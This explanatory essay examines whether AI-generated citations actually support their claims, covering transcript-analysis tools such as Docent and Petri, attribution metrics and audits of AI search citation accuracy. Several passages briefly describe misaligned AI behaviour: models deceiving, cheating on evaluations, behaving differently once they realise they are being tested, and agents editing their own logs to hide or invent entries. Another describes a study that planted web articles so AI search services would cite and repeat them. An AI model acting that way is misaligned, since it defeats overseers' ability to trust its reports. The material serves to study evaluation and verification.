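Docent divides an analysis into query steps and reading steps. Query steps use database commands to select, group and count runs. Reading steps ask a language model for a summary or judgement of a text. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* explains that a developer can turn on citations for a reading step, which requires the model to ground its answer in passages from the text it was given. If the model is given only the last five messages of a transcript, those messages keep their original numbers, so the citations still lead to the right place in the full transcript.

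Each step can cite only the items passed directly into it. Suppose one step summarises 100 transcripts and the next sorts the summaries into groups. A final claim that agents often gave up after a failed installation can cite the summaries, but not the messages in which the agents gave up. To check the claim, a reader has to follow it to a summary and then to a transcript, and either link can be wrong.

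Transluce calls the full list of steps behind a report its "audit trail". The query steps are easier to verify, because rerunning a query on the same data gives the same count. But when a query counts labels that a model assigned in a reading step, the count can be exact even if many of the labels are wrong.

Petri, which Anthropic launched in October 2025, links judgements about a single transcript to the messages in that transcript. An auditor model puts the model under test in a simulated scenario, and a judge model scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The nonprofit Meridian Labs now develops it.

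In Petri's original version, the judge cited quotes, each with a short description, as shown in *Scorer*, a page of that version's documentation. Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* explains that in the current version every message has an ID, such as M12, which the judge includes in its summary and in its justification for any score above the minimum. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the viewer links these explanations to the messages, so a user who doubts a score can go straight to them.

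Meridian Labs' *Scanner Tools* describes how Inspect Scout, a related tool for analysing transcripts, handles such references. One function numbers the messages before the model reads them. Another finds the references in the model's answer and matches them to the original messages. As with block IDs, this can detect a number that doesn't exist but not one that points to the wrong message. A message number is also less precise than a quote when the message is long, as the output of a test command can be. Reviewer models at NIST, the US standards agency, also return message numbers with their judgements when they check transcripts for cheating on evaluations.

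A judgement can cite the right messages and still mislead. Meridian Labs tells users to check first whether the auditor set up a coherent scenario and whether the tested model realised it was being tested. If the model did realise this, the messages accurately record what it did in the test but are poor evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

### Running a claim

An agent's log can be a complete record of its session, unlike a set of web pages on a topic, so a reviewer can use it to check that something did not happen. If the log records every command and no test command appears in it, the agent didn't run the tests. Transluce's method relies on this. The check only works if the software around the agent writes the log, since an agent that could edit its own log could remove or invent entries.

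Another advantage of code is that a reviewer can run it. Rerunning the tests is better than following a link to the agent's test output, because the agent chose which run to cite and may have changed the code since. Many teams already have software that runs the tests on every pull request, and a claim that the tests pass should link to that result instead of the agent's log.

To check a claim by running the code, the reviewer needs a working copy of the program and a safe place to run it, and large test suites can take hours. Some actions shouldn't be repeated just to check them. If an agent reports that it emailed a customer, for example, the log is the best evidence available.

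Judgements about transcripts fall in between. Petri's users can have a different judge model score an existing transcript without repeating the test. If the two judges disagree, a person should read the messages. Agreement is some reassurance, but both judges may have made the same mistake.

For three of the four claims in the shop example, a command would be more useful than a link to a passage. For "updated every caller", the summary could include the search the agent used to find the callers. A reviewer could rerun it in a second and see whether any uses of `pricing.total` remain, such as the forgotten one in `invoice.py`. The reviewer would still have to read the command, because a search that covered only the checkout folder would find nothing even if uses remained elsewhere.

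## What it means for a source to support a claim

In the shop example, the claim "All tests pass" links to the log line "12 passed". Some reviewers would accept the line as support, but others would object that a thirteenth test may have failed or never run. Testing the second premise, that the passage supports the claim, requires a definition of support exact enough to settle such disagreements.

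### The "according to" test

Liu and colleagues' audit used the definition of attribution from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2023). A claim *s* is attributable to a passage *P* if a generic hearer, meaning an idealised ordinary reader, would affirm "According to *P*, *s*" with a chosen level of confidence. In practice, researchers ask a pool of real people.

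The main example is a paragraph about the Beatles guitarist George Harrison. It says that he was born on 25 February 1943 and that his first solo album came out in November 1968. The claim being checked is that he was 25 when the album came out. The paragraph doesn't state his age, but the claim passes because the test allows inferences that an ordinary reader would make, such as subtracting one date from the other. If Harrison had been born in mid-November, the claim would fail because a reader couldn't tell from the month of release whether he was 24 or 25.

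Raters also have to judge the claim in its context. If a chatbot replies "he was 25 years old", a rater can't check the reply without knowing who "he" is and when he was that age. Rashkin and colleagues therefore have raters first decide whether they understand the sentence, given the conversation so far, and only then compare its full meaning with the source. Raters also need to know when a sentence was written if its meaning depends on the date, as it does in any summary that uses the word "currently". A source that dates George Harrison's death to 2001 supports "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" if the sentence was written in 2021, but not if it was written in 2010.

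The phrase "a chosen level of confidence" allows readers to be more or less strict. A lenient reader would affirm that, according to the log line, all tests pass, while a strict one would affirm only that twelve did. A team that relies on such links has to choose how strict to be, because the definition doesn't specify it. When Liu and colleagues had three people judge each of 250 answers, pairs of judges agreed more than 82% of the time on every type of judgement. That is high, but the verdict on some claims still depends on who judges them.

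### Citation recall and citation precision

Liu and colleagues grade each citation by how much of its sentence the cited page supports: all of it (**full support**), some of it (**partial support**), or none of it (**no support**). An irrelevant page and a page that contradicts the whole sentence are both graded as no support. This is fine for scoring a search engine, but a reviewer should treat the two differently, since an irrelevant page leaves the claim unproven while a contradictory one suggests that it is wrong.

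Two measures summarise a whole answer:

citation recall = sentences fully supported by their citations taken together / all sentences that make a statement about the world

citation precision = (F + P) / N

Here N is the number of citations in the answer, F is the number that fully support their sentence, and P is the number of partially supporting citations that count. A partially supporting citation counts only if the sentence's citations together support all of it and none of them does so alone. Liu and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol. Both citations count if one page supports only the claim about cardiovascular health and the other supports only the claim about cholesterol.

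The answer about the Webb telescope has three sentences and three citations. The first sentence, about what the telescope is for, has no citation. The second cites a NASA page that doesn't support it and a CNN page that partly supports it. The third is fully supported. The table shows the scores for this answer and for two altered versions. The first version replaces the NASA page with NASA's 2022 page showing Webb's picture of a planet, taking "first" to mean Webb's first. The other version adds a citation to an imaginary page that supports the whole second sentence.

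| Version of the answer | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1/3 = 33% | (1 + 0)/3 = 33% |
| With the right NASA page | 2/3 = 67% | (1 + 2)/3 = 100% |
| With the right NASA page and one page that covers the whole sentence | 2/3 = 67% | (2 + 0)/4 = 50% |

In the original, the CNN page gets no credit because half of the sentence citing it still lacks support. In the last version, the reader has better evidence than before, but precision halves because the two partial citations have become redundant. That penalty is reasonable if every extra link takes up the reader's time, but it means low precision isn't always a sign of bad evidence.

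Liu and colleagues count sentences rather than claims because there is no clear linguistic definition of a claim. The original Webb answer has a recall of 33% by sentences, but it would have 50% by claims, since it contains about four claims and two have support. Recall also gives equal weight to every sentence about the world, even one as obvious as "The Pope is Catholic".

An answer can score 100% on both measures and still not answer the question. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, DeepMind's GopherCite replied that strawberries are the only fruit that wear their seeds on the outside, and quoted a page containing that sentence. Menick and colleagues report that raters marked this reply as supported but not as plausible, their term for a reasonable reply to the question.

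### Support and truth

Neither formula takes into account whether a claim is true. Menick and colleagues measured how far truth and support can differ by testing GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit false answers. Raters first saw each answer with its quote and judged whether it was supported and plausible. They then saw the same answer without the quote, next to lists of correct and incorrect answers, and judged whether it was literally true. They rated 59.3% of the answers supported and plausible, but only 22.4% truthful. At least 36.9% of all answers, the difference between those figures, were therefore supported and plausible but untrue. The gap would be much smaller on ordinary questions, which aren't chosen to elicit false answers.

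When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page that gives the company's slogan as "it gives you wings". Raters marked the answer as supported, although their instructions were to reject any answer they knew to be false. Their comments suggest they could see the answer wasn't literally true.

The "according to" test should arguably have caught this one. The page reports a slogan without endorsing it, so a careful reader wouldn't affirm that, according to the page, the drink gives people wings. Stricter judges would therefore have narrowed the gap between the two figures, but they couldn't have closed it, because a source can also be plainly wrong.

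The format encourages such answers. GopherCite had to attach a quote to everything it claimed. It could quote the slogan to support the false answer that Red Bull makes people grow wings, but it was unlikely to find a page that denied this. The version in this test wrote sixteen answers to each question, and a second model, trained on raters' preferences, picked the best. The second model was given only the quote, not the rest of the document, so little in its input would have led it to score the slogan lower.

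The myth that people use only 10% of their brains is so popular that people have written articles to debunk it. When asked how much of the brain people use, GopherCite quoted one of these articles and correctly answered "all of it". A model could also have answered the Red Bull question correctly with "caffeine", which is easy to source. Still, a rule requiring quotes favours written falsehoods over truths too obvious for anyone to have written down.

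Quoting evidence made little overall difference to how well the model did on these questions. Gopher, the model DeepMind built GopherCite from, was truthful more often, at 31.0%, but partly because it gave more uninformative answers. GopherCite's answers were both truthful and informative 22.2% of the time, compared with 21.2% for Gopher.

A true claim can also have a link that doesn't support it. The AI company Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, in late 2025 and again in early 2026. It used one language model to assess whether each overview was correct and another to assess whether the linked pages supported each sentence, and checked both models' accuracy by hand. Search Engine Land reports that across 4,326 searches, the overviews' accuracy rose from 85% to 91% after Google upgraded the underlying model. But the share of correct overviews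 whose links didn't fully support them rose from 37% to 56%, according to the news site The Decoder.

Together, these figures imply that the share of overviews that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to 40%. The answers were correct more often but harder to verify from their sources. A reviewer who opens one of these links and finds no support can't tell whether the answer is wrong or just badly sourced.

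### Support and the quality of the source

When checking a summary of a contract or a log, a reviewer mostly needs to know whether the document supports the summary, because the question is what the document contains. For an answer drawn from the web, the reviewer also has to judge whether the page is credible. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave that judgment to other measures.

Some of these pages are written by language models. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. They collected the text of 19,154 cited pages and ran it through Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated writing. Pangram flagged 3,056 pages (16%). The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

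The true share is probably higher. Pangram made no mistakes on 200 human texts, but it missed 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated material. If it missed the same proportion of the cited pages, the true share would be about 23%.

Allaham and Diakopoulos stress that AI-generated text isn't necessarily bad, and some of the flagged pages came from a US government archive of medical papers. But 28 of the flagged pages came from a self-described "AI-powered research tool" whose homepage includes the admission that "Accuracy is hard". A reader who follows a link there may find full support for the claim, but that support would only be another AI system's output.

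People can also write pages for AI systems to cite. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, invented a concept and confirmed that none of ten AI search services had any information about it. They then used ordinary accounts to publish articles about it on nine platforms, including Medium and the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu. Within seven days, eight of the ten services had cited the articles.

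Once a service had first cited the invented concept, it cited the articles in 62.9% of its later answers on the subject. In 32.2% of those answers, it repeated a distinctive phrase or figure that the researchers had planted. When the researchers wrote about a topic that people already discussed online, the shares were much lower, at 18.8% and 3.5%, and only three services cited the articles at all. Planting therefore works best on obscure subjects, where readers are also least able to notice that something is wrong.

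The method is also cheap. The researchers paid a marketing firm $14 to promote another made-up topic, and the firm published 13 posts on five platforms. One AI search service cited one of the posts within an hour. This was a single purchase, so it shows that the method can work, but not how often.

These articles would pass the support test easily, because their authors wrote them to answer the questions that the researchers then asked. Each one also contained at least three signs of authority, such as statistics or quotations. A cautious reader might open a second link to confirm the first and find an article by the same people on a different site, which would not be independent confirmation.

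Opening the link can still expose a careless fake. Several chatbots began treating "bixonimania", a disease a researcher had made up, as real after reading her fake papers about it. As Futurism points out, the papers referred to *Star Trek* and *The Simpsons*, so almost anyone who looked at them would have realized they were fake.

### Claims that a short span may not support

Even when a source is reliable, a short span from it doesn't always support the claim. One common problem is a dropped qualifier. Asked whether microwave ovens destroy nutrients, GopherCite answered "No" and added that microwaving food "might actually promote nutrient retention". According to the page it quoted, microwaves "usually" don't destroy nutrients, and they promote retention in "some cases". Raters marked the answer as supported. That is fair for the point about retention, because "might" is cautious, but "No"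 is a stronger claim than the page supports.

A short span can support a claim like this if it includes the qualifier, so the reviewer should read the whole sentence and preferably the ones around it. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, describes the same problem in academic writing, where an author cites a real paper for a stronger claim than it supports. A database can confirm that the paper exists, but someone has to read it to find the exaggeration.

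Other claims need several passages and an inference. Rashkin and colleagues imagine a source that gives the running times of the three *Lord of the Rings* films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and a claim that the trilogy runs for 558 minutes. If the figures are in different places, it takes three short spans together to support the claim. The reviewer has to open all three and add up the figures. They also have to know that these films make up the trilogy, and assume that the claim is about the cinema versions and not the longer ones. A reviewer can easily check the three figures and forget to check the sum. GopherCite could attach only one quote to an answer, so it could not support a claim like this from separate passages.

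Negative claims are harder to support. Menick and colleagues give the example "No US President was ever an AI researcher". A short passage can support that claim only if it states the same denial. Otherwise, a reviewer has to check the occupations of every president. In a long document, it is more practical to search for relevant terms, but searching a contract for "penalty" will miss a clause about a "late fee". Menick and colleagues suggest having a second AI system look for a counterexample and accepting the claim if it doesn't find one. This gives the reviewer less to read, but the result is only as reliable as the second system's search.

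A statistical claim has a similar problem. Menick and colleagues' example is that less than 30% of Wikipedia articles about plants contain the word "foam". If a source has published the percentage, one sentence from it is enough to support the claim. If not, someone has to count the articles, which a program could do. Counting is harder when someone has to judge each item. Suppose a summary of 400 customer complaints claims that most are about late delivery, and links to three that are. Those links show that such complaints exist, but they are no evidence that most complaints are about late delivery, because the model could have picked them to fit the claim. The reviewer would need to see how all 400 were classified, or read a random selection.

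Some sentences pass judgement on a whole document, such as "The committee was broadly sceptical of the plan". If the chair said so in closing, a link to that remark is enough to support the sentence. Otherwise the judgement is the model's own, and a link to one sceptical comment only illustrates it. To check it, the reviewer would have to read the full transcript, or at least each member's main contribution, and two fair-minded readers might still disagree about "broadly". A better summary would state that five of the seven members spoke against the plan and link to what each of the seven said.

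## How often cited web pages fail to support the answer

The second premise, that the passage supports the claim, can have a few exceptions but not many. In a summary with forty claims, a failure rate of 5% leaves two claims unsupported, while a rate of 40% leaves sixteen. Researchers have published rates across that range and beyond for AI tools that answer questions from the web. Some of the variation reflects differences between the tools, but much of it comes from differences in what the researchers counted.

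### Four search engines in 2023

In February and March 2023, Liu and colleagues put 1,450 queries to each of four services. The queries included old Google searches, questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and essay questions from the entrance exam for All Souls College, Oxford. Thirty-four paid raters judged the answers.

| Service | Sentences fully supported | Citations that support their sentence | Usefulness, out of 5 |
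|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% | 4.50 |

YouChat lowers the average for sentences, which is 65% across the other three services. The type of question also matters. Citations fully supported 63.4% of sentences when the query was an old Google search with a short answer in Wikipedia, but only 44.3% for the All Souls essay questions. Liu and colleagues suspect that when a search finds no page that answers the question, the service writes unsupported sentences anyway.

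The services with the most precise citations gave the answers that raters found least useful, and the correlation between citation precision and usefulness was -0.96. Liu and colleagues attribute this to services copying text from the pages they cite. The cited page almost certainly supports a copied sentence, but the sentence may not answer the question. When the researchers asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution from the pages it cited, so its citations were accurate but its answer was of little use.

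The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The correlation of -0.96 can be reproduced from the four pairs of averages in the table, so it rests on four data points. It doesn't show that, within any one service, better-cited answers are less useful. The evidence for copying depends heavily on Bing Chat, whose wording was by far the closest to its sources. Among the other three services, Perplexity copied least yet had the highest precision.

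### Counting claims and counting answers

In a much newer audit, *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026, of which 7,583 produced an AI Overview. They used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, to split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each claim with the pages its overview cited. The model classified 11.0% of the claims as unsupported.

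For 7.0% of claims, no cited page mentioned the point. For example, one overview said that Coachella tickets were available on AXS, but none of its sources mentioned AXS. For another 2.7%, a cited page contradicted the claim. One overview described Artemis II as a mission that orbits the Moon, but according to a page it cited, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. For the remaining 1.4%, the cited pages disagreed with each other.

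In Oumi's test, 56% of correct overviews in early 2026 had links that didn't fully support them. Xu and colleagues found that only one claim in nine was unsupported, but 58.1% of whole overviews contained at least one such claim. The two studies therefore agree closely when counted by overview, although Oumi's figure leaves out incorrect overviews.

An answer fails if any of its claims is unsupported, so longer answers fail more often. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of being supported, the chance that all the claims in a ten-claim answer are supported is 0.9^10, or about 35%.

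Readers of a well-known medical audit have also confused statements with responses. The audit, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), used a system called SourceCheckup to write medical questions, collect answers from language models, and check whether the cited sources support the statements. Xu and colleagues, who appear to be citing this study, report that 50% to 90% of statements lack full support. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports the figure as up to 90% of responses. The figure does refer to responses, and reading it as a share of statements makes medical answers seem much worse than they are.

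SourceCheckup used GPT-4 as the judge. In the 2024 preprint *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, GPT-4 agreed with a panel of doctors 88% of the time. That is good for a task that involves judgement, but they still differed on about one verdict in eight.

### Which page has to support the claim

The 11.0% for AI Overviews may be too high. Xu and colleagues didn't collect text from social media and video sites, which made up 14.2% of the citations, so a claim taken from a YouTube video could look unsupported. If those sites supported every claim that might be affected, the rate would fall to about 5.3%.

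Weather forecasts also caused false alarms, because the temperature on a page had often changed by the time the researchers' software fetched it. Only 48% of claims in the climate category passed, compared with 95% in health. Google may well have reported the right temperature in these cases, but a reader who opens the link a few hours later will also find that the page no longer shows it.

In another respect, the 11.0% understates the problem, because a claim passed if any page cited in the overview supported it. The median overview cited eight pages, so a reader who opens the link beside a claim may find no support there even though another cited page supports it.

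Chatbots often seem to cite pages that don't support their claims. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) traced claims to the pages that the chatbots had found. Among claims that at least one of these pages supported, only 30% to 46% were supported by the attached citation, though this was the most common source of support. Others were supported by a page cited elsewhere in the answer, or by a page that the chatbot had found but never cited, which a reader relying on the links couldn't check. Claims that none of the pages supported were less factual than the rest, so missing support is some evidence of error.

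The automated judge may also have overstated how often cited pages supported the claims. Two people reviewed 100 of its verdicts, 20 for each of five labels, and agreed with 98. Both errors favoured the overview. The judge labelled 84.6% of all claims as clearly supported, but the reviewers checked only 20 of those verdicts and rejected one. If a similar share of the rest were wrong, the true failure rate could be several percentage points higher.

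### Deep research tools

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether deep research tools, which run many searches before writing a long report, cite more carefully than ordinary search. The tests, run in August 2025, covered nine public tools and modes. They used 168 questions on debate topics, such as why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels, and 135 research questions from experts, for a total of 303. GPT-5 split the answers into statements and judged whether the cited pages supported them.

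Citation accuracy in the table is the share of citations whose linked page supports the statement. The last column gives the share of all statements relevant to the question, with or without a citation, that none of the listed sources supports.

| Tool | Citation accuracy | Relevant statements without support |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, deep research | 79.1% | 12.5% |
| YouChat, deep research | 72.3% | 74.6% |
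| Copilot, Think Deeper | 62.1% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity, deep research | 58.0% | 97.5% |
| Gemini, deep research | 50.3% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5, web search | 31.4% | 58.9% |

The ordinary search modes of Bing, Perplexity and You.com had a citation accuracy between 40% and 68%. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues give a range of 40% to 80% for deep research tools. GPT-5's web search, which isn't a deep research mode, falls below that range. Gemini's figure is uncertain because it is 50.3% in their results table but 40.3% in their discussion of the table.

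Perplexity's deep research reports show why one measure isn't enough. They averaged about 30 statements but only about six citations, so a citation accuracy of 58% describes a small part of the report. That accuracy is also hard to reconcile with the last column. Six citations at 58% accuracy should support three or four statements, but the last column implies that fewer than one relevant statement per report had any support. Both figures can be correct only if nearly all the accurate citations belonged to statements that GPT-5 considered irrelevant to the question.

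Some of the published numbers may be copying errors. For example, GPT-5's deep research mode scores exactly 87.5% on three different measures, which is unlikely to happen by chance. The judge is also less reliable than those in the other audits. Its verdicts on 100 statements had a correlation of 0.62 with human verdicts. If the judge and the humans each found half the statements supported, they would have agreed on 81.

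The small differences in the table therefore mean little. The gap between GPT-5's two modes, 79.1% against 31.4%, is probably too large to be an artefact. It suggests that the same product can cite well or badly depending on which mode the user chooses.

### Ten models in 2026

Seo and colleagues' *Verified Misguidance* is the largest of these audits. Between 26 March and 9 April 2026, they put 11,200 questions from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange to ten models from five companies. They chose communities, such as those on medicine and personal finance, where good answers require expertise and businesses have an interest in what people believe. They then paired each citing sentence with the text of the page it cited, and GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, judged all 761,495 pairs.

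Seo and colleagues report that 30.6% of citations distort their sources. The judge sorted each citation into one of five groups:

| Verdict | Share of citations | Counted as a failure? |
|---|---|---|
| The page supports the claim | 61.2% | No |
| The claim is stronger or broader than the page | 7.1% | No |
| The page argues the opposite | 1.1% | No |
| The claim comes from a different context | 6.1% | Yes |
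| The claim isn't on the page | 24.5% | Yes |

It is odd to pass a citation when the page contradicts the answer. A reviewer would want to count all four kinds of problem, which gives 38.8%.

"Distort" is also a strong word for the largest group of failures, in which the claim isn't on the cited page. Some of these claims are true, although Seo and colleagues call them "fabricated". In one case, a version of Grok described the structure of YOLO v1, an image-recognition system, and cited a tutorial. The tutorial didn't contain the details, which were correct but came from the original research paper.

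The judge was also sometimes too strict. Someone asked in what sense it could be true that 99% of people infected with Covid-19 have no significant illness. GPT-5 replied that if "significant" means death, about 99.4% did not die, and cited a page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The judge labeled this fabricated, and Seo and colleagues add that "99.4%" doesn't appear on the page. But the page gives estimates of 146.6 million infections and 921,000 deaths, which imply that 0.6% died and 99.4% survived. The "according to" test allows this kind of inference. Nobody knows how many of the other failures are like this one, but the error would count most against models that do more calculation.

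The results vary widely by model:

| Model | Claim missing or from a different context | Unsuitable source | Answers with at least one flawed citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.3% | 30.1% | 71.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.1% | 31.7% | 89.5% |
| Perplexity Sonar Reasoning Pro | 18.0% | 31.5% | 79.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.0% | 33.5% | 82.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.1% | 30.1% | 94.0% |
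| Perplexity Sonar | 34.1% | 30.0% | 94.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 40.5% | 24.8% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5 | 42.3% | 8.0% | 84.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 42.6% | 24.6% | 96.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 44.9% | 14.2% | 89.7% |

Seo and colleagues write in their abstract that up to 96% of users encounter a misleading citation, but elsewhere they put it at up to 90%. The last column supports the 96% figure, which is the result for the worst model, although they counted answers, not users. No maximum in their results matches 90%. The column also includes answers whose only flaw is an unsuitable source. Counting only failures of support, the share of answers affected ranges from 35.6% for Claude Haiku to 91.8% for Grok with reasoning.

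Claude Sonnet's answers had an average of 12.7 checkable citations each. If each citation had an independent 13.1% chance of failing, about 83% of the answers would contain at least one failure, but only 62.9% did. Either the failures cluster in some answers or the number of citations varies a lot between answers.

When asked one question, how much vitamin A there is in a gram of fish oil, all ten models concluded that standard supplements contain hardly any, but a reader could have confirmed only some of their answers by opening the links. Every citation from the two Claude models supported the sentence it was attached to, while 80% to 100% of citations from the Google and Perplexity models did not.

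### Accurate citations of unsuitable sources

A source may support a claim and still not be good enough for the reader's purpose. *When fluency outpaces provenance* makes this point about health information. Seo and colleagues scored how suitable six kinds of publisher are for each of ten subjects, from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest). A wiki or forum scores 5 for programming questions and 1 for medical ones. By this standard, 27.1% of citations were to unsuitable sources. The share was 38.3% in medicine, law and finance and 21.1% in other subjects.

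Models that cited more faithfully tended to choose worse sources. When asked why people should avoid exercise after giving blood, Claude Haiku repeated a list of symptoms almost word for word from a fitness app's blog. The citation is accurate, but the blog is a poor source for a medical question. GPT-5 chose a better source, the CDC page, but cited it inaccurately, according to the judge. GPT-5 took 41.8% of its citations from official institutions, compared with about 12% for the Claude models.

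The data from Seo and colleagues don't show that a model has to choose between faithful citations and suitable sources, although the researchers call this a trade-off. Models from the same company get similar scores, so the ten models are closer to five independent cases. GPT-5 did better than GPT-5 mini on both measures. Perplexity's reasoning model had 18.0% unfaithful citations, compared with 34.1% for the standard model, while its share of unsuitable sources was only 1.5 percentage points higher. A company could presumably combine a model that cites faithfully with a better method of choosing pages.

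Another limitation of the grid is that it scores a page by its publisher and subject, not by its content, so a doctor's blog and a quack's blog would get the same score on a medical question. The survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) reports that Vykopal and colleagues, who measured source quality differently, found 71.4% to 86.3% of sources credible, depending on the assistant and the topic. Xu and colleagues found no close connection between the quality of an overview's sources and how faithfully it represented them, so a reader can't take a respectable source as a sign that the claim is accurate.

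### How often scholars misquote their sources

People misrepresent their sources too. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies that checked about 32,000 references in medical publications. "Quotation" here means any claim attributed to a source, including a paraphrase.

An estimated 16.9% of quotations were wrong in some way. About half of these, or 8.0% of all quotations, were major errors, which usually means the source doesn't support the claim at all. In one case, the writers claimed that patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, have an intact immediate memory span, and cited a source that didn't mention the syndrome. Minor errors are slips such as writing "42 patients" where the source had 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

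The estimated error rate depends on whether one divides the errors by the number of sources or by the number of times they are cited. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, a review by Jergas and Baethge (2015), put the total error rate at 25.4%. Writers often cite a source several times, but many of the reviewed studies reported only the number of sources. When Baethge and Jergas adjusted for this in 2025, the same 28 studies gave a rate of 17.0%.

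The studies cover work published from 1984 to 2022, and Baethge and Jergas found no trend in error rates over that period. Rates vary widely between studies, so another study of the same kind could plausibly find anything from 5% to 46%.

This baseline applies only to claims that have a citation. None of the 46 studies checked for uncited claims that needed one, so there is no figure for human writers to compare with the 48.5% of sentences that lacked full support in 2023.

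### Why the rates differ

A stricter definition of support can by itself raise the failure rate several times over. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested three models on unsolved questions in biomedical research and checked 4,649 of their citations to real papers and trials. The source fully supported the claim in 37.4% of cases, partly supported it in 46.7%, and was the wrong source in the other 15.9%. The failure rate is therefore 16% if partial support counts as support and 63% if it doesn't.

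Three of the other reviews also separate serious failures from lesser ones, so it is possible to compare them at both levels.

| Source of the figures | What the researchers checked | Serious failures | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baethge and Jergas | Quotations in medical publications | 8.0% | 16.9% |
| Xu and colleagues | Claims in AI Overviews, against any cited page | 11.0% | 15.4% |
| *OpenBioRQ* | Citations by three models | 15.9% | 62.6% |
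| Seo and colleagues | Citations by ten models | 30.6% | 38.8% |

For AI Overviews, the last column also includes claims that the cited pages support only in vaguer terms. By these figures, the overviews are about as accurate as medical articles. The comparison favors the overviews, though, because a claim in an overview could be supported by any of about eight pages, while a quotation in an article had to match the source it named. The ten models in Seo and colleagues' audit did worse than medical articles on both measures, although the two Claude models may come close.

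Automated judges add their own errors, which inflate the reported failure rate most when failures are rare. Suppose 10% of claims lack support, and a judge is wrong about a tenth of the supported claims and a tenth of the unsupported ones. It flags nine-tenths of the unsupported claims (9% of the total) and a tenth of the supported ones (another 9%), so it reports a rate of 18%, nearly double the true one. If 40% of claims lacked support, the same judge would report 42%. Replacing the judge can also change the result. For *OpenBioRQ*, one model judged 15.9% of the citations to be wrong, while a version of Anthropic's Claude Opus put the share at 10.6%.

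Researchers also differ in how they handle missing pages. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues left out the roughly 15% of pages that their software couldn't read. Seo and colleagues left out 36.8% of citations for the same reason, mostly links to forums, blogs and social media. Because such pages are often unsuitable sources, Seo and colleagues describe their failure rates as lower bounds. That makes sense for the rate of unsuitable sources, but a forum post isn't obviously less likely to support the sentence that cites it. Xu and colleagues kept claims that might depend on missing pages, so they may have counted some supported claims as failures.

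Readers can't open some of the missing pages either, which bears on the first premise. Seo and colleagues found that 14% to 16% of the links from Google's two models had never been reachable, compared with 2% to 5% for the other models. One of GPT-5's links led to a US government climate report whose website had closed the previous year. The report was real and an excellent source, but readers could not check it at that address.

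The questions also differed. Trending searches are mostly about sport and entertainment, where a news page often states the answer outright. Stack Exchange users tend to ask for explanations and advice that no single page contains. Support was also weaker for essay questions than for factual ones in 2023. The rates for web search are even less useful for judging a summary of a contract or an agent's log, where the tool already has the right document and only has to find the right line.

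In March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave AI search engines extracts from news articles and asked them to identify each article, including its publisher and web address. People often mention this test alongside these audits. It is informative for publishers who want credit for their work, but it doesn't measure how often a cited page supports a claim. A service can fail the test and still cite good evidence for its answers to ordinary questions, or identify every article and then misreport what the articles contain.

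### Whether citations are improving

Nobody has repeated the 2023 audit with the same questions and standards, so we can't tell whether the failure rate has risen, fallen or stayed the same. Perplexity appears in three of the audits, but under different conditions each time. In 2023, 27% of its citations failed. In 2025, 42% failed in its deep research mode. In 2026, 34% failed for its standard model and 18% for its reasoning model.

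The best evidence of change over time is Oumi's test, in which AI Overviews became more accurate after an upgrade but harder to verify. The test covered only one product over a few months, but it shows that a model can improve without its citations improving.

Gemini 3.1 Pro cited slightly less faithfully than the smaller Gemini 3 Flash, and Claude Sonnet did no better than the smaller Claude Haiku. Seo and colleagues conclude that the company's search system matters more than the model, because differences between companies account for 88% of the variance in the models' average faithfulness scores. Across individual citations, however, which of the ten models wrote the answer explains only about 9% of the variation in faithfulness.

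A reader can therefore improve the odds by choosing a tool that cites faithfully, but any particular link may still fail to support the answer. Seo and colleagues warn that the ranking could reverse within a quarter, and newer models have since replaced several of the ten they tested.

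## Whether readers open the links, and what citations do to trust when they do not

The third premise is that reviewers open the links. Most of the evidence comes from people looking things up for themselves, and they rarely open them.

### How often people open links

The largest record of AI answers comes from web search. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) draws on 900 US adults who let an app record their browsing in March 2025. They ran 68,879 different Google searches, and 18% of these produced an AI Overview. People clicked a source cited in the overview on about 1% of visits to pages that had one.

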